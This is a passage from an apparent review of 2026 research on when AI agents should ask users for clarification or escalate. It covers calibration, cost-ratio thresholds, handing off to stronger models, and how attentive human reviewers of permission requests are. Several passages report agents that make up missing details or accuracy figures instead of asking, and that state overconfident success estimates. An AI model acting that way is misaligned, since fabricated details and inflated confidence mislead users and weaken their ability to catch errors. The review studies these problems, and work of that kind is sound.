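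Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result is above 1. At 80% accuracy, a ratio of 4 gives 0.8, so the model should act, while a ratio of 10 gives 2, so it should escalate. The trained model made the right choice nearly 100% of the time, even on the film data, which the researchers had left out of its training.

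Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the model made the right decision only about 84% of the time. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up the accuracy, usually as something between 75% and 85%. Such a guess is good enough if an error is 2 or 50 times as bad as escalating, because the thresholds are then 50% and 98% and the exact accuracy rarely matters. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. The model had learned to apply the rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right, and an agent about to delete a table usually won't have that figure in its prompt.

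### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

A single probability also doesn't show why the agent is unsure. An agent told to buy "a shirt" may be unsure because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts, or because the customer didn't mention a size. Asking the customer is the obvious way to get the size, but it may not make a difficult search easier.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report doubts about the request separately from doubts about their next action. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (nothing missing) through 0.5 (at least one preference left open) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chose an action and stated its confidence that the action would help. If it rated the request 0.5 or higher, it had to ask for clarification.

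Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household chores, after removing details from half of the requests. The table compares separate ratings with a simpler prompt that let the agent ask questions but had it give only one confidence figure. The scores are F1, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (how often a request was incomplete when the agent asked) and *R* is recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about).

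| Model | Shopping, one figure | Shopping, separate ratings | Chores, one figure | Chores, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separate ratings raised the F1 score in nine of the ten comparisons. But half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, and only three of the scores with separate ratings are clearly better than that. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking more often. On the chores, DeepSeek asked about 93% of the incomplete requests, but 41% of the requests it asked about were complete. GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests, but nearly all the requests it asked about were incomplete.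 It made the right choice more often than DeepSeek (76% against 64%), despite its lower F1 score. On the shopping tasks, however, GPT-5.1 asked about barely a tenth of the incomplete requests.

The confidence figures can rank cases, but they aren't probabilities. On ordinary shopping tasks, GPT-5.1's final confidence under the simpler prompt separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.86, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.48. Across all the prompts and task sets, the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and the model was always overconfident. Matsnev suggests that an agent that has just chosen an action tends to justify it. Someone could use the confidence figures to choose which purchases to check, but an agent that treated its stated 90% as a probability in the escalation rule would act far too often.

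The ratings of the request can't serve as probabilities either. When Matsnev raised the cutoff for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on the chores, DeepSeek's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. The same rating evidently means different things in different models, so a developer would have to find a suitable cutoff for each one.

Even when an agent knows what information it lacks, asking for it may not be worthwhile. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a traveler wants the morning flight, and the right flight is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Booking the morning flight is worth 6 points on average, so asking first can add at most 4. If the wrong flight is worth 9 points instead, booking immediately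 is worth 9.6 on average and asking can add at most 0.4, even though the agent is just as unsure.

In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. But Dong and colleagues told the agents how much success was worth, for example 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis, which users rarely do.

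### Updating the estimate during a task

An agent also learns about its chances as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes how a small model could keep a running estimate of its own success and use it to decide when to hand over to a stronger model. The estimate changes with each new signal, such as how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{failure})}.$$

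In Shaikh's simulation, the small model starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5. A signal that is only 4/9 as likely in a successful attempt as in a failed one would lower the odds to 1.5 × 4/9 = 2/3, or a 40% chance. A second such signal would lower the chance to about 23%.

Whether 40% is low enough to hand over depends on how much of the task is left. At the last step, the threshold is *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of success, *γ* is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the stronger model were always right, this would be the same rule as for escalating to a person. In the simulation, *q* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.15 and *L* is 1, so the threshold is 75% and a model at 40% should hand over. Before the last step, the best threshold stays between 2% and 8%, because another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may provide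 useful evidence. A model at 40% should therefore keep going.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) discusses another advantage of waiting, which is that agents can correct some of their errors without help. But Shaikh's small model only writes text, which someone can throw away. If an agent's next step is to delete a table that has no backup, it has to decide before that step whether to ask, even if further evidence would be easy to get afterwards.

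Shaikh also tried a simpler version with a fixed threshold and two small Qwen models on 257 programming tasks. The weaker model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the stronger one 80.9%. Letting the weaker model hand tasks over partway through solved 74.7%, and the two models together generated about as many tokens as the weaker one would have alone. Waiting until the weaker model had finished took about 40% more tokens for a similar result. Token counts understate the cost of handing over because the stronger model's tokens are more expensive. The stronger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one got wrong, so handing those over would not have helped.

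The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh made some failing attempts produce the same signals as successful ones. As their share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, but the model asked for help less often, handing over 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

### Questions that come too late

Waiting for more evidence makes less sense when only the user has the missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from tasks and then gave them to the agent at fixed points during the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through, and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer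 helped.

In Gulati and colleagues' tests on programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The paper's abstract concludes that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the results support this only in some cases.

The agents often asked late or not at all. Each model was tested in 100 sessions on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

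Data from ordinary use are a little more encouraging. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warns that the agent may still not be stopping at the right moments.

### How a question changes what people check

Asking can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. Each person saw one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say she wanted to install it herself, then get a recommendation for a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

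| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted good recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the replies followed the preferences people had just given. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations as for good ones, so the questions didn't help people tell them apart. People also accepted mistakes more often when the assistant had asked about the thing it got wrong (60%) than when it hadn't (43%). They may have assumed the assistant had already dealt with that part. Their general trust in the assistant did not change measurably.

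The decisions had no real consequences, and the experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more personal reply. Still, it suggests that an agent should check its work most carefully on the points it has asked the user about, because the user may not check them.

### Weighing interruptions against errors

The escalation rule assumes that the person makes the right decision, which is less likely if the agent interrupts her all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. To test how carefully users review requests, the company had a research firm replace one request with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of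 the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

If the person catches an error with probability *r*, asking prevents only that share of the errors, and the threshold becomes

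$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{r\,c_w}.$$

For the table without a backup, the confidence above which the agent should act without asking falls from about 99% with a perfect reviewer to 92% with one who catches 13.6% of errors, and to 79% with one who catches 5%. The agent is 90% sure, so asking the reviewer who catches 5% would take more time than it saves on average. The agent should still copy the table before deleting it if it can, because a copy would reduce the possible loss from eight hours to ten minutes.

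People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. The same users who reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests reject 39% of its plans, although plans also leave more room for disagreement. One question about the plan may protect a developer more than fifty about individual commands.

How burdensome a question is also depends on what else the person is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a person who supervises several agents at once. One agent, building a daily sales report, needs to know which time zone to use, while another needs to know whether shoppers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting for it each add a separate burden. Each agent can also search old records for the answer, which takes time but leaves the person free to help the other agent.

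An agent should therefore consider more than its own uncertainty when deciding when to ask. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it works. In simulations, a method that took all the agents' needs into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumed that the agents knew how likely a search was to succeed and that people's answers were always right. The agent with the database table could ask about it as soon as the doubt arises and, until the developer replies, work on the parts of the fix that don't touch the table.
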